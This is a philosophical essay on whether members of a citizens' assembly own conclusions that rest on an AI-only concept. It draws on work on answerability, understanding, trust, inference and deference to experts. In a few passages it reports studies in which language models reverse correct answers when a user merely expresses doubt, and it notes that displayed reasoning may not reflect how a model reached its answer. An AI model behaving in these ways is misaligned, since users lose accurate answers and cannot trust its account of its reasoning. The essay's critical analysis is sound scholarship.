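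Taken literally, Locke and Kant seem to want people to work everything out for themselves. The *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's (2006) description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and relies only on their own faculties. Hardly anyone could live like this. Such a person would have to do without most of history and medicine, and could not even be sure of their own date of birth. They could still depend on others for their concepts, as Burge's patient did when he diagnosed arthritis in his own thigh.

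Philosophers have described several less demanding ways in which a belief can be a person's own doing. Most were writing about responsibility, understanding or trust, so their views need some adaptation to serve as accounts of ownership.

### Being answerable for it

Perhaps a conclusion belongs to a person if others can rightly ask them to defend it. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, calls this being answerable, and takes the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intentional action. Suppose we ask someone why they are pumping water to a house, meaning what reason they have for doing it. "For no particular reason" answers the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money is in their pocket. But replying that they didn't know they were pumping water is like replying that they have no pockets, because it shows that the question rested on a false assumption.

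Hieronymi suggests that we assume the person has settled the question of whether to pump. Similarly, someone who believes that the butler did it has settled for themselves whether he did, so it makes sense to ask for their reasons. They needn't have deliberated, because having the belief counts as having settled the question. If they see that their reasons are inadequate, they will give up the belief, insofar as they are rational.

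What people have settled in this way makes up their view of what is true and what matters. Hieronymi argues that others are judging this view when they call someone generous or petty. This is a good reason to connect answerability with ownership, because it explains how a belief can belong to a person more closely than an allergy does, even though people choose neither. A member could vote against Plan A to catch an early train, but could not believe for that reason that Plan A is low in K, since the train has no bearing on whether it is. The member could perhaps take a pill that produced the belief, but they would have chosen only to take the pill.

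Answerability is easy to achieve, however. Hieronymi allows that "there must be a reason" is sometimes an adequate answer, so a member who says that the AI must have its reasons might count as answerable. She also notes that some people would want to treat beliefs produced by hypnosis as an exception. She doesn't need to decide whether they are one, but an account of ownership does, because a hypnotised person can be asked for reasons and will often give some.

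The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini has a similar but more demanding view. In her view, intellectual autonomy is the proper exercise of an ability to form, revise and sustain beliefs responsibly in the light of one's own reasons. This again raises the question of what makes something one's own. If the member's reason is that Plan A is low in K, and the member has that reason only because the AI supplied it, one can still ask whether the reason is the member's own.

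### Being able to explain it

Someone who can only say that the AI must have its reasons seems to have left the thinking to the AI. On a stricter account, a conclusion belongs to a person only if they understand why it is true. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, describes such understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why giving to charity is good can explain that it helps people in great need, and can work out what to say about similar cases, such as a charity that wastes most of its money.

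Hills has listed six abilities in her work on the subject. If p is the conclusion and q is the reason why it is true, a person who understands why p can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p from the information that q
4. draw the right conclusion from information that is similar to q but not the same
5. give q as the explanation when told that p
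6. give the right explanation of a conclusion that is similar to p but not the same.

The fourth and sixth abilities matter because they are hard to fake. A member who had only memorised the AI's explanation of what is wrong with Plan A could recite it convincingly, but would not know whether it still applied if the AI moved the reservoir upstream and halved the plan's budget. This is also a good way to read Locke's fairy money, since a borrowed conclusion becomes worthless when someone tries to use it in a new situation.

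This needs one amendment to work as an account of ownership. Hills holds that nobody can understand why something is true if it is false, so if ownership required understanding in her sense, nobody could own a false conclusion. But if a member adds up the costs of Plan A without help and gets the total wrong, the mistake is surely the member's own. It seems better to require that people use these abilities to reach the conclusion, whether or not it is true.

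Many philosophers have concluded that understanding is a kind of know-how, like being able to swim, because it involves abilities. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that these are instead the same abilities people have whenever they know an ordinary fact. For example, someone who knows that the library closes on Mondays can answer questions about its hours and infer that a trip on Monday would be pointless. If Sullivan is right, members who don't understand why they should reject Plan A know too little about K, rather than lacking some special skill, and each new thing they learn about K may bring them closer to understanding.

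### Having good reason to trust the source

Fricker described the completely self-reliant person to argue that people should not try to be one. People manage their beliefs badly if they consider only their own opinion when they know someone else is much better placed to answer a question. So a person can govern their own thinking and still take a great deal on trust, provided they judge well whom to trust and about what.

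Fricker sets fairly strict conditions for this. The speaker must be sincere, in a position to know, and better placed than the listener, and the listener must recognise all of this. The listener must also be unaware of any significant contrary testimony. For most subjects, this last condition offers some protection. A patient who gets a strange diagnosis, for example, can ask another doctor. It offers very little with K, because nobody else can contradict the AI.

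On this account, a member can own the conclusion about Plan A without being able to classify a single plan. One might object that such a member owns only the decision to trust the AI. If a woman chooses a good stockbroker and the broker buys shares in a copper mine, she chose the broker, but it sounds odd to call the view that the price of copper will rise her own conclusion. Fricker could reply that the woman now believes the price will rise, for a reason she has assessed herself, and that only an expert could make such a belief much more their own. This reply seems right that her belief is reasonable, but is less convincing as a case that she has reached a view on copper.

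Trust that nobody has thought about is different. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, describes how the religious views common where people grow up can "slip in through the side-door", alongside whatever they accept from explicit teaching. In the same way, a person could pick up a word that everybody in the assembly uses, along with the judgements people usually make with it.

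### Acquiring it in the right way

The accounts above mostly concern what a person can do or say now, but how they came to hold the conclusion may also matter. The *Introduction* starts from Joseph Raz's idea that autonomous people determine the course of their own lives, which rules out coercion and manipulation. Applied to beliefs, this suggests that a conclusion is a person's own only if they did not acquire it through a process that bypassed their judgement.

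The philosopher Alfred Mele gave a well-known argument that history matters, although his example is about values. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she decided, after much thought, that philosophy mattered more to her than anything else. Beth is just as talented but has a more relaxed life. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Afterward, Beth defends her devotion to philosophy as well as Ann does, and would revise it in response to the same arguments. Most people think that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, at least at first. If so, ownership can't depend only on what people are like now.

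This account has trouble with concepts learned in childhood. Nobody judged whether to acquire the concept of fairness, or the language they now use to think about it, but surely some of their views about fairness are their own. John Christman's version of the historical approach avoids this problem by asking whether the person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it at the time. Most people would not have resisted learning what "fair" means, whereas the old Beth would have been horrified. An assembly could also use this test by showing members a record of how they came to accept K and asking whether they object to any of it. But a process that made people accept K might also make them approve of the process, so it would be better to ask some people who had not been through it.

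### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

People can also reach a conclusion without inferring it. In an example from Boghossian (2014), whenever a depressed man thinks that he is having a good time, he can't help then thinking that the world is full of suffering. The first thought causes the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first. Boghossian therefore proposes that to infer a conclusion, a person must take their premises to support it and draw it because they do.

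The proposal bears on ownership because it concerns what makes something a person's reason. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) argues that people's responsibility for managing their beliefs can't be explained without it. He describes a very explicit kind of reasoning in which people consider something they believe, ask themselves what follows from it, and are struck by an answer. Before they accept the answer, they check that it is at least as plausible as the idea that their original belief is false. He thinks this is more common than philosophers tend to admit. For example, people reasoned this way before the 2016 American election if they asked whether the evidence really showed that Donald Trump was very unlikely to win.

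Most reasoning is much quicker. Someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night concludes at once that the streets are wet. Boghossian accepts that this person doesn't seem to think consciously about what supports what, although an adult could. In another of his examples, a child called Jack sees Jill's bicycle while the two are playing hide and seek. A young child can draw a conclusion from such a clue without having any idea of what it is for one thing to support another.

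Critics therefore object that the condition demands too much and may even be impossible to meet. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, the person seems to need to reason from that belief as well, which would require another belief about support, and so on. Lewis Carroll raised much the same problem in an 1895 story, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept its conclusion until Achilles has written down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. Achilles never finishes, because the tortoise makes the same demand each time a premise is added.

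The taking condition has weaker versions. According to *Inferential transitions*, implicit taking requires only that a rule built into the person's mind guides the move from one thought to the next. Explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the move. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, rejects the condition but tries to explain its appeal. Nobody can sensibly think, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are." An account of inference has to explain what is wrong with this thought, and Hlobil doubts that Boghossian's account does.

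Someone who does not grasp K can meet even the strong version of the condition for the assembly's main argument. Anyone can see that the two premises about K support rejecting Plan A, because the support comes from the argument's form and would be just as clear if "K" were a nonsense word.

It is different if a step depends on what K is. Suppose the AI tells the members that Plan D is Plan A with a smaller reservoir, and that Plan D must therefore be low in K as well. They don't know why a smaller reservoir would make no difference. They may accept the conclusion, but they would do so because the AI said so, which is a different argument from the AI's. People who lack a concept can use it in logic, but they can't follow reasoning that depends on its content. Boghossian's condition concerns only the step from premises to conclusion, so someone can meet it while accepting every premise on someone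 else's word.

### Three members of the assembly

Suppose that three members have all concluded that the assembly should reject Plan A, which is one of the complicated plans.

Ruth grasps K. She can classify new plans as well as the AI can, and she can explain why Plan A is low in K and what is wrong with that. (If she can explain K in full, it is no longer a concept only an AI can explain, but her case is a useful comparison for the others.) Oskar can classify only simple plans and knows it. He has checked how the AI's past advice turned out, and he tells anyone who asks that he is relying on the AI. Nell is no better than Oskar at classifying plans, but she has used the word "K" so often that she no longer thinks of it as the AI's concept. She read in the assembly's papers that Plan A was low in K, and she took this in as she might have taken in the plan's cost.

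The table shows whether each of them owns the conclusion on each account. The last row applies Boghossian's condition to the step from the two premises about K to the conclusion.

| Account | Ruth | Oskar | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Understanding | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoned trust | Yes, without needing it | Yes | No |
| History | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Condition on inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

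Ruth owns the conclusion on every account, as long as the AI taught her K with examples and arguments rather than by manipulating her. Suppose instead that she could classify plans but not explain her classifications, like Leibniz's painter, who can tell that a picture is bad but not what it lacks. She would then be missing several of the abilities on Hills's list, so on the understanding account she would only partly own the conclusion.

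Oskar is answerable because he has a reason that bears on the question, he knowingly chose to rely on the AI, and he would reconsider if he learned that it had made a series of bad mistakes. But he can't explain what is wrong with Plan A. "The AI says so" is a reason to believe that the assembly should reject the plan, but it isn't the reason why the assembly should reject it, since the plan would be just as bad if the AI had said nothing.

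Nell's case is the most complicated. She has settled the question of Plan A, so we can ask why she would reject it, and she might say that it leaves too little room for people to change their minds. That may be sensible, but it isn't why she believes what she does. If someone refuted it, she would probably look for another reason to give instead of changing her view. If someone told her that the AI had misclassified half of last year's plans, she might not see what this had to do with her. She is answerable in that she owes people an answer, but her belief depends little on the answer she gives.

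The reasoned-trust account implies that she doesn't own the conclusion, because she has never asked whether to trust the AI about Plan A. It is less clear whether anything bypassed her judgement. Nobody deceived her, and in the first week she knew where the word came from. On Christman's test, the answer depends on whether she would have objected if she had noticed her habit forming, and people might differ about that.

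The verdict would change if Nell had accepted the report about Plan A in the first week, after considering the AI's record, and had since forgotten doing so. Boghossian argues that unless a person reconsiders a belief, it keeps its original basis, even if they can no longer remember what that was. In the long proofs he discusses, a mathematician who can't keep every step in mind has to rely on memory and written notes, but still believes the theorem because of the proof, not because they remember checking it. On this view, Nell would still be relying on her earlier judgement that the AI was trustworthy. She would be in roughly Oskar's position, except that she couldn't say what her belief was based on.

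### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts disagree most clearly about Oskar, who owns the conclusion unless ownership requires understanding. They disagree partly because people ask whose conclusion it is for different reasons. Some want to know who must answer for it, and others want to know who can reason further with it. Suppose the assembly rejects Plan A, chooses Plan B, and a town floods. The residents are entitled to an explanation from Oskar, and saying that the conclusion was never his would be a poor excuse. But if next year's assembly asks him for advice on a new plan, he can only refer them to the AI.

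The difference also affects what people can learn from a vote. If a hundred Ruths independently examined Plan A and all rejected it, their agreement would be good evidence against the plan. If a hundred Oskars rejected it because they had all listened to the same AI, their vote would be evidence that the AI seemed trustworthy to a hundred people, but it would add little evidence against the plan beyond the AI's own report. People who set up an assembly to find out what citizens think of a plan therefore have a reason to want more than answerability.

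Nell does no better than Oskar on any of the accounts, and on most she does worse. Yet she would probably feel more strongly that the conclusion was hers, because she uses "K" without thinking of the AI. Feeling that a conclusion is one's own is therefore poor evidence that it is, and the feeling may even grow as people lose track of what they depend on. Using K may also commit both of them to a general rule about plans. Neither has knowingly accepted such a rule, but Oskar at least knows that there could be one.

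Ownership seems to come in degrees, whether it depends on understanding, trust, history or answerability. Locke thought that people have real knowledge only to the extent that they consider and comprehend things for themselves. A member might have Hills's abilities for most plans about housing but for none about energy, or might have better or worse grounds for trusting the AI. A process can also engage a person's judgement more or less. Others either can or cannot ask someone for reasons, but people differ in how many further questions they can answer. Oskar can say that he would reject Plan A because it is low in K, but if asked why it is low in K, he can only refer to the AI. Ruth could answer questions for an hour, and although she would eventually have to stop, as everyone does, she would stop at something she could judge for herself.

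These degrees don't form a single scale. A member who has learned half of K may understand more than Oskar does but trust less wisely, for instance by no longer checking complicated plans with the AI. Some kinds of improvement are also much easier than others. Someone could put Nell in Oskar's position in an afternoon, by reminding her where the word came from and showing her the AI's record. Putting Oskar in Ruth's position would mean teaching him K, which may take years or be impossible.

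## What changes when the only expert is an AI?

On most subjects, nearly everyone is in Oskar's position. People believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the studies, and many of them could not follow the statistics. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such beliefs can be entirely rational. But his experts were human, and other people could check their work, learn their skills and eventually replace them. When the AI classifies complicated plans by K, no person could check its work, learn its skill or replace it.

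### When it is rational not to think for oneself

Hardwig describes an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none, but who has good reason to think the expert has looked into the matter properly. Hardwig holds that this gives the layperson good reason to believe the claim, even if they could never carry out the inquiry and would not understand the evidence. For example, he believes relativity physics is correct, though he struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he doubts he could ever follow the case for it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check less of what it knew.

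He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about their symptoms and then overrules the doctor replaces a better judgement with a worse one. Laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good, so a rational patient may have to drop an objection that still seems convincing.

Hardwig also claimed that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not that what he says is true. Worsnip reports in *Deference to Experts* that philosophers have since moved away from this view, because a reliable person's word is evidence for what they say. On the newer view, Oskar has evidence that Plan A is low in K, but he understands no better why it is.

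Most of Hardwig's examples are about relying on other people for evidence, but in one he relies on someone else for a concept. A physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig confirms that the physicist's credentials are unsurpassed, but he doesn't know what a quark is or what makes a particle fundamental. He asks whether he now knows that what the physicist said is true, and finds the idea of knowing it without understanding it even more paradoxical than knowing something without evidence.

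Hardwig approaches the puzzle through a physics paper with ninety-nine authors. Their experiment recorded 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty years between them collecting the data, after a similar amount of work on the equipment. Five groups in different places then analysed more than two million photographs. Hardwig says that in such a paper, many authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number. All ninety-nine were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

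Hardwig offers two ways to describe what such a team knows. Perhaps each author knows the result vicariously, without having all the evidence and maybe without fully understanding it. Or perhaps no individual knows it and only the community does. The second option preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what is known, but the knower is then sometimes a community rather than a person.

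Neither option quite fits the assembly. The physicists relied on each other mainly for evidence, and some physicist could presumably explain any given word in the paper. If the members and the AI together count as a community, that community may know that Plan A is low in K. But the members would not understand what the community knew, no matter how they pooled their own knowledge.

### How borrowed facts depend on shared words

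Sanford Goldberg, an American philosopher, has argued that the two kinds of dependence are closely connected. *Anti-Individualism*, Adler's review of Goldberg's 2007 book of the same name, explains the argument. A hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker only by reliably working out what the speaker has claimed. People manage this even with strangers whose other beliefs they know almost nothing about. If a stranger on a platform says that the Leeds train is cancelled, everyone in earshot understands the same thing. Goldberg thinks this is possible only because public norms settle what the words mean, whoever says them.

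On this view, people defer to others about what words mean because they rely so much on others to tell them facts. Goldberg contrasts this with Burge, whom he reads as starting from deference and using it to show that the contents of a person's thoughts depend on other people.

Adler doubts that the hearer has to recover exactly what the speaker meant. Two people may differ on whether to call an eighteen-year-old an adult, yet understand each other well enough for most purposes because their uses of the word overlap so widely. The members' rough idea of K might be good enough for discussing simple plans. But for complicated plans, they have no settled use of K that could overlap with the AI's.

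Goldberg's argument also shows how "K" differs from ordinary technical terms, which have public norms that even experts must follow. A doctor who called a broken leg arthritis would be misusing the word, and a patient with a dictionary could point this out. At least at first, the only norms for "K" come from the AI's own practice, so nobody could catch the AI using the word consistently but wrongly.

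### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has an especially strong view of how much weight people should give to an authority. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) starts from the fact that nobody can get outside their own mind to check whether their faculties work. People can only trust their faculties and use them as well as possible to get the truth, which she calls being conscientious. A conscientious person will sometimes judge that they are more likely to get the truth by believing what someone else believes. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) explains that, on Zagzebski's view, the fact that this authority believes something should then replace the person's own reasons about it instead of being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption.

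The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the AI is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a member is right about 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 per cent of the questions, and the AI will be right on six out of seven of those. A member who always follows the AI will be right 90 per cent of the time, while one who overrules it in a random quarter of the disagreements will be right 82.5 per cent of the time.

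But people don't have to choose at random. Jäger points out that a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has never considered. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but the instructor may well not have known why Bocheński had chosen the greater height.

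Preemption also gives an odd result when the member and the AI in the example agree. If they reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is right is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 93 per cent. A member who threw away their own reasons would still put it at 90 per cent. Jäger cites a more general argument by Katherine Dormandy that a claim is more probable given the authority's word and an independent reason than given the authority's word alone.

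Jäger's other main objection is about understanding. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's approach Hobbesian and proposes a Socratic one. In his Socratic approach, a good teacher wants pupils to see which of their own reasons were good, which were bad, and how much each one counts. Pupils can't learn this if they drop all their reasons and repeat the teacher's conclusion.

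This objection seems right about teachers, but it less clearly refutes preemption as advice for someone who needs an answer today. A person can rely entirely on a doctor's diagnosis now and study the subject later. The objection is more serious if the pupil will never understand the subject. The AI could be a Socratic authority on the budget or on fairness, where the members have their own reasons to put in order. It could be a Socratic authority on K only as far as the members can follow its descriptions.

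*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues against preemption for AI on the grounds that the usual objections are stronger when the authority is a machine. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. It also lacks the hesitation and visible self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert is beyond their expertise. And a doctor who gives up their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict may have no other reasoning to replace it.

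Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which users add the AI's output to their other reasons. In practice, he proposes that they defer to a reliable AI unless one of four things is true:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
4. The user has an independent reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

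These exceptions are sensible for a program that reads chest scans, but most of them are harder to apply to K. People can't validate the AI on complicated plans because they have no correct answers to compare with its own. No human authority can disagree with it. A member may know something that the AI doesn't, such as that the valley it proposes to flood contains a graveyard, but can't tell whether a graveyard makes any difference to K. The remaining exception is evidence of recurring errors, which people could find only by looking at how the AI's advice turned out. So when the question is whether Plan A is low in K, Lange's rule comes close to requiring the members simply to defer.

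The same conclusion follows from the arithmetic. If a member who does no better than a coin toss on complicated plans agrees with the AI, the chance that they are right is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent, the same as for the AI alone. Because the member's judgement adds no information, it makes no difference whether they combine their own reasons with the AI's judgement or replace them with it. Worsnip makes a related point about laypeople who lack the training to read climate data. Below some level of competence, including one's own judgement is likely only to make things worse.

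The members know what Plan A costs and who would have to move, and these reasons bear on whether the assembly should reject the plan, even if they have no bearing on K. A member could therefore reasonably accept the AI's classification without question and still vote for the plan. Preemption is most tempting where people lack the concept, but lacking the concept gives them no reason to extend preemption to the rest of the argument.

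### Can an AI be an authority at all?

Zagzebski and Jäger were thinking mostly of people. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which might exclude AI. The German philosopher Rico Hauswald instead argues that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises his case: users and AI systems differ in knowledge much as laypeople and human authorities do, the systems are similarly opaque, and people defer to them in a similar way. Lange adds that some AI systems already surpass human specialists in narrow areas, and that calling them authorities is so plausible that we have a reason to reject any definition that requires beliefs.

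One could reply that people also rely on clocks without treating them as authorities. Jäger suspects that theories and instruments have authority only in a secondary sense, because people produced them. For many purposes it makes no difference whether an AI is an authority or an extremely good instrument, since people should rely on either if it works. But people can check an instrument against something else, as when they test a new thermometer in boiling water. They have no such check for K on complicated plans.

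Jäger defines authority relative to a goal, so the same person can be an authority for someone who wants true beliefs but not for someone who wants to understand. Jäger notes that an authority may be too far ahead of a layperson to be much use, because the layperson can't follow the vocabulary or the background theory. On this definition, the AI could be an authority for members who want to classify plans correctly but not for members who want to know what K is.

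### What stands behind a human expert

When a patient relies on a doctor for the concept of arthritis, at least one person understands the concept, other people can learn it, experts argue with each other over its use, and experts answer for their mistakes. These conditions make patients safer, though patients rarely think about them.

Not every expert needs to grasp every concept. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, argue that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable that experts often assert things they know only at second hand. The chain of deference only has to end somewhere, as the Groundedness Thesis requires, and the AI may be able to end it. But the assembly has nobody who grasps K and will also have to drink the water and pay the taxes under the plan. Such a person could tell the others whether K was worth what they would give up for it. The AI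 can give its opinion on this, but it won't have to live with the plan.

Training people to use a concept keeps it in use after its first experts have retired, and also tests whether there is anything to learn. If people who trained separately agree on new cases, they have probably learned to detect something real. Alnasser and colleagues used a test like this in their study of how language models respond to disagreement. They wrote definitions for several features of a reply, and two people applied them independently to the same 100 replies. On the four main features, the two agreed 77.5 per cent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. Kappa was 0.91 for whether a reply contained an apology, which is evidently an easier concept to pass on than the researchers' other categories.

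No person could pass this test for K on complicated plans. But engineers could train a second AI on the first one's classifications and check whether the two agreed on new plans. The concept would then not be lost if one machine shut down. Future assemblies would still depend on someone keeping one of the systems running, whereas a medical concept can remain in use after any one hospital closes.

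Arguments between experts may matter even more. *Disagreement and Deference* (Friend and Ludlow, 2003) is a dialogue in which a student, Harvey, maintains that people must earn deference about meaning by answering challenges. His friend Calliope objects by describing an island where seven castaways each have a different speciality. Everyone defers to the Professor on "quark" and to a film star on "style", and nobody ever disagrees. Harvey answers that the Professor had to prove himself, for example by building a radio out of coconuts.

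Calliope then asks why building radios isn't enough. Harvey answers that competence in a field doesn't settle how far an expert's authority over words extends. A botanist calls tomatoes fruit, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that they were vegetables and therefore subject to import tax. A cook uses the word in a third way. Which expert people should follow depends on what they are doing, and an expert who wants others to adopt a word has to argue for it.

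Harvey probably exaggerates when he says that deference always requires the possibility of disagreement. Many people defer to chemists about "water" without having considered an alternative. But he is right that an expert should be able to defend a classification against rival ones, since anyone can memorise a list of names. He also thinks that laypeople need some grasp of a concept before they can test an expert. A tree farmer can test a stranger by asking them to tag a few trees whose species the farmer already knows. The members can likewise test the AI on simple plans, but they learn little from this about how well it handles the plans they need it for.

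Harvey's point about tomatoes leaves the assembly more power than it might seem to have. Its members can't judge whether a plan is low in K, but they can still decide where K should matter. They might use it to choose a reservoir but not a school. If the AI began to call their friendships low in K, they could refuse to defer to it on that subject.

Finally, a doctor who makes a bad mistake may have to explain it to other doctors, and may lose the right to practise. When an AI makes a mistake, its company can pay compensation and engineers can retrain the system, but somebody must first recognise the mistake. If Plan B fails in thirty years, the AI may have misjudged how high the plan was in K, K may have been the wrong thing to look for, or the assembly may have been unlucky. A court could order the company to pay, but it could not tell which of these had happened without relying on an AI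 again.

### How AI systems respond to a challenge

Alnasser and colleagues studied what happens when users object to an AI's answer. They gave 14 language models 210 questions from seven fields, including health, law and history. After each answer, a simulated user challenged it, for example by calling it completely false or saying that the model wasn't qualified to advise. Another model classified all 32,340 replies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

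The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of the replies, replaced it with a different one in only 1.5 per cent, and softened or dropped it in the rest. An apology appeared in 33 per cent of the replies, but 59 per cent of those replies repeated the original claim. GPT-5.2 gave up its claim in 0.8 per cent of cases, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent.

These figures don't show which models behaved well, because the researchers did not measure how often the original claims were true. Most of the challenges also contained no argument, and an expert who is right should not give in to a bare "that's baseless". The opposite failure, giving in too easily, is more worrying. Alnasser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result. A member who got the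 AI to change its verdict on Plan A just by expressing doubt would have learned nothing about K. More recent models may respond differently, but the members would still have to work out whether an AI had changed its verdict for a good reason.

When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to someone else, often a doctor, in 57 per cent of cases. For legal advice the figure was 49 per cent. An AI with a concept that no human has could refer the members only to another AI.

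### Could several AIs contest one another?

The assembly might do well to ask five AIs from different companies to classify Plan A and point out mistakes in each other's reasoning. This would restore some of the peer scrutiny that a single AI lacks. Hardwig observes that bias matters less among experts than between an expert and a layperson, because an expert's peers can test the arguments and will discover the bias. If one of the AIs was built by a company with a stake in Plan B, its bias would be easier to detect with four others checking for it.

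Agreement between AIs is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Suppose each AI is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If two of them make unrelated mistakes and give the same answer, the chance that it is right is 0.81/0.82, or almost 99 per cent. If the second always copies the first, the chance stays at 90 per cent. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the chance is about 94 per cent. Worsnip makes the same point about human experts, and mentions Jennifer Lackey's reply that real experts never merely copy each other because they check some of each other's work. AI systems that learned from much the same text may share more of their mistakes than human experts do, but even partly independent critics add some evidence.

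The critics would be most useful on questions that the members can follow. One AI might show that another had misread the budget or classified two identical plans differently, and anyone could check this. But suppose one AI says that Plan A's tunnels make it low in K, and another replies that tunnels don't matter. The members could not tell which was right, so they would have to choose the AI that sounded more confident or eloquent, or count votes.

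Goldberg discusses a similar case, young children, who believe much of what they hear and are poor at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones. He argues that they can still gain knowledge from what people tell them, because parents keep unreliable speakers away and correct the children's mistakes. A good set of AI critics could protect the assembly in the same way, and members who relied on them might come to know a lot about plans. But parents expect their children to take over the checking one day, and nobody can promise that the members will ever be able to do that with K.

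### Would people notice what they were missing?

Experiments suggest that people often overlook their dependence on others for concepts. In *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, the psychologists Jonathan Kominsky and Frank Keil (2014) asked people to estimate how many differences they could name between pairs of things, such as a ferret and a weasel, and later had them try. Both adults and children overestimated what they knew, and the effect was stronger in young children. The adults were well aware that they could get the information elsewhere. They also judged themselves accurately on another task involving words, so they were not overconfident about everything. It seems people can mistake knowing that two words differ in meaning, and that somebody could explain how, for knowing the difference themselves.

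In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found a similar effect for explanations. They told people about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows without a source of light. Some people read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. Nobody was given the explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they thought scientists had one. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when scientists had an explanation but kept it secret.

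It is unclear what this last result implies for K. The explanation of K is not secret, and the AI will answer questions about it at any hour, so the members may feel that they have access to the explanation, although the answers help them only with simple plans. If the feeling of understanding depends on whether an explanation seems available, a patient and talkative AI might produce more of that feeling than a silent one, even if the members learned no more. Nell's confidence with the word "K" would then be an ordinary human reaction.

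Many AI systems also show users some of the steps they seem to take to reach an answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to defer to them. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a thinker. They don't think this is enough by itself, since people also see each other as thinkers but wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine. To defer, people must also see the system as better informed or more intelligent than themselves. The visible reasoning then seems to show that the system has good grounds for its answer, even though it may not reflect how the system reached it.

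Lack and colleagues draw on other researchers' experiments rather than running their own. In one, clinicians saw AI outputs with different kinds of explanation, and many didn't notice when two explanations stressed opposite features. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some of them said the model must know something they didn't. In a set of experiments on skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while experienced doctors were better at resisting bad advice. Lack and colleagues also report that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it.

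The skin experiments are the closest to the assembly's case, because they suggest that an AI can more easily mislead people without the relevant training when it explains its answers. When plans are complicated, every member is a layperson. Lack and colleagues suggest actively discouraging people from asking AI systems for such explanations. This advice doesn't suit a concept like K, because members can learn about it only from the AI's explanations. It would be better to test members on new plans after each explanation, so that they could compare how much they had learned with how much they felt they had.

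### Can a group own what none of its members can explain?

The assembly as a whole rejects Plan A, and perhaps a group can own a conclusion that no single member could. Hardwig gives a schematic example of knowledge spread among people (he uses letters rather than names). Ann knows one fact and Ben knows another. Carl takes Ann's word for her fact and knows what follows from it. Dora takes Ben's word and Carl's, and knows that their two claims together imply a conclusion. No one has all the evidence for the conclusion. If nobody could reach it in any other way, it seems that either Dora knows it secondhand or the four know it together.

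The members of an assembly might share an explanation of K. One understands how K depends on rivers, another how it depends on money, and a third how the two combine. None could explain alone why Plan A is low in K, but together they could answer whatever a resident asked. Even if ownership requires understanding, it would be reasonable to say that this assembly owned its conclusion, provided that the three had worked together. If they had never discussed their parts of the explanation, they couldn't tell whether the parts fitted. According to Hardwig, the physicists did work together, with a few drafting the paper before the team met to argue about the analysis and how to present it.

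But if the members could divide K up in this way, people could explain it together, so it would not be an AI-only concept. With a true AI-only concept, the members' partial explanations don't cover the complicated plans, however the members combine them. In Hardwig's example, this would be like replacing Carl with a machine whose step from the first fact to the next nobody else could follow. Dora might still have good reason to accept the conclusion, but the humans in the chain could no longer explain it, even together.

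Such an assembly could still own its conclusion in the ways Oskar does. It can publish its reasons, take questions and reverse its decision. It can also test the AI more thoroughly than one person could, by having some members check past advice while others look for inconsistencies. If reasoned trust is enough for ownership, a careful assembly may have a better claim to its conclusion than any of its members has.

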